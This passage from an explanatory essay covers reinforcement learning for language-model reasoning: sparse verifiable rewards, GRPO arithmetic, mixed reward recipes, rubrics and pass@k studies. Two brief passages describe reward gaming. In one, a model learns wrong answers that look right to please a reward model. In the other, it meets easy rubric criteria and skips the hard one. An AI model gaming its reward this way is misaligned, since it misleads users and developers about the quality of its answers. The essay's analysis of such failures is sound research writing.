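Step labels are also expensive. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls them the gold standard for assigning credit, but an expert or a formal checker has to examine every step. Lightman and colleagues estimated that labelling convincing wrong solutions, rather than random ones, made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Later projects, listed in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024), produce the labels automatically by Monte Carlo estimation. A program has the model complete the solution many times from a given step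 and counts how often the final answer is right. This needs no human judgement, but it works only where a program can check the answer. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) finds that step-by-step and fine-grained rewards work well in mathematics and coding but are hard to extend to open-ended tasks.

### One success in a thousand attempts

If a program can check the answer, training can use the result as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is typically 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes this reward as clear but sparse.

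On hard problems, this reward is sparse in the same way as the lock without lights. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 16 answers per batch. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 1.6\%$$

In the other 98.4% of batches, all the rewards are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem then contributes nothing to the GRPO update, because every reward equals the group's average and so every advantage is zero. On average, the model needs about 63 batches to find one success.

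When a success does appear, it has a large effect. With one right answer in 16, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the right answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has one of −0.26. If training raises the success rate to one in 20, 56% of batches of 16 contain a success. Progress is therefore slow at first and then speeds up, if the model finds the first few successes.

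A reward model would grade all 16 wrong answers and rarely give them identical scores, so nearly every batch would produce an update. That helps if the scores reflect progress, such as a correct first half. If the reward model has learned to prefer confident and tidy answers, the update makes the language model better at writing wrong answers that look right. But *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that rule-based checks don't scale to complex tasks.

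### Combining checks, preferences and rubrics

Developers now commonly use both preference rewards and checked rewards. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe that trains on about a million comparisons and then applies checked rewards to about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, first learns from checked answers on a large scale. Its final stage uses checked rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. These recipes show that the two kinds of reward can work in one pipeline, but not how much each contributes. They also largely apply the two to different types of prompt, so they provide little evidence about what happens when both apply to the same answer.

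Under GRPO, adding the two rewards together would make the model train almost entirely on preferences on the hardest problems. Suppose the total reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a preference score, weighted so lightly that any correct answer beats any wrong one. If all 16 answers are wrong, only the preference scores differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales those differences up to the same size, however small the weight. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division, so a small weight would still limit the effect of the preference scores.

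A written rubric falls between a check and an overall preference. It lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain, and a language model grades the answer against the list. Lambert classes rubrics as a form of AI feedback. With five yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, an answer can get any of six scores, so failed answers can still get different scores. But partial credit can mislead, as it did for the bicycle that circled its starting point. A model may learn to satisfy the four easy criteria and never attempt the harder fifth.

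### Whether training finds new solutions

Since a model learns only from answers it has sampled, reinforcement learning might only make solutions the model could already find more likely. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training does nothing more, the trained model's advantage should disappear when the original model gets enough attempts.

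In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. Across mathematics, coding and image-based problems, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

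Suppose, for example, that the original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and that training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model solves only A, for an average of 50%.

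Yue and colleagues also tried to make the model explore more. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the original model still solved more problems when given enough attempts. Raising the randomness of the trained model's answers didn't close the gap either. Adding a small KL penalty left first-attempt results about the same and made results at 128 attempts much worse. Stiennon and colleagues had given exploration as one reason for the KL penalty, so this is some evidence against using it for that purpose. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

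Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, similarly report that more questions lose a verified solution during such training than gain one.

One reply is that pass@*k* counts lucky guesses, since a model that guesses often enough will get some answers right, particularly when the answer is a small whole number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that trained models then do better than the original models at every number of attempts. This weakens the evidence from mathematics, but it doesn't explain the results in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the original model's solutions to 25 hard school-level problems that it had answered correctly, and found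 valid reasoning for 24 of them.

Longer training might also change the result, but continuing the same run isn't always enough. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run caused a sudden drop in coding performance. The researchers restored progress by making the current model the new reference for the KL penalty and resetting the optimiser, which calculates the model's updates.

### Shortcuts that the original model hardly ever found

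Commercial language models are trained on so much data that it is hard to tell whether one has seen a method before. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language of letter strings. The model first learned rules for replacing one string with another, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and received a reward only if that letter was correct.

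On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more text than the model was allowed to write, so it had to find shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, which combines the two rules above. The original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It first got better at the basic rules, then began to combine them, and later reused the combinations on other problems.

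This is good evidence that training on a sparse reward can produce methods that the original model almost never used. But 60% of the training problems had a solution that fit within the limit, so the model could earn rewards on easier problems from the beginning and develop shortcuts from there. Also, 1,024 failures don't prove that a solution was impossible, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would fail that many times in a row more than a third of the time.

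The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers. Fine-tuning improved results faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid because it copied every step of a successful answer, including false ones that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discouraged steps that were more common in failed answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar expansion with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

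Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger versions and use arrangements of operations that did not appear in training. However, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning builds new skills only if the model already has the basic ones.

### Getting the first success

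A model that has the basic skills for a task won't improve through reinforcement learning if it never combines them by chance. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on tasks that combined several operations. Some versions could perform every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, so they earned no reward and failed to improve. Adding a modest number of worked examples of the combinations was enough for reinforcement learning to produce large gains.

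Cai and colleagues used the same remedy on competition mathematics. They sampled each problem 256 times to find the ones at the edge of the model's ability, then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 such problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model's solutions supplied information that the reward didn't, as the expert's recordings did in Montezuma's Revenge, so the gain isn't evidence that reinforcement learning explores well on its own.

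These studies used answers that a program could check, not human preferences, so they don't directly measure exploration in RLHF. But RLHF with PPO or GRPO also learns only from answers the model has sampled, so it faces the same limit.
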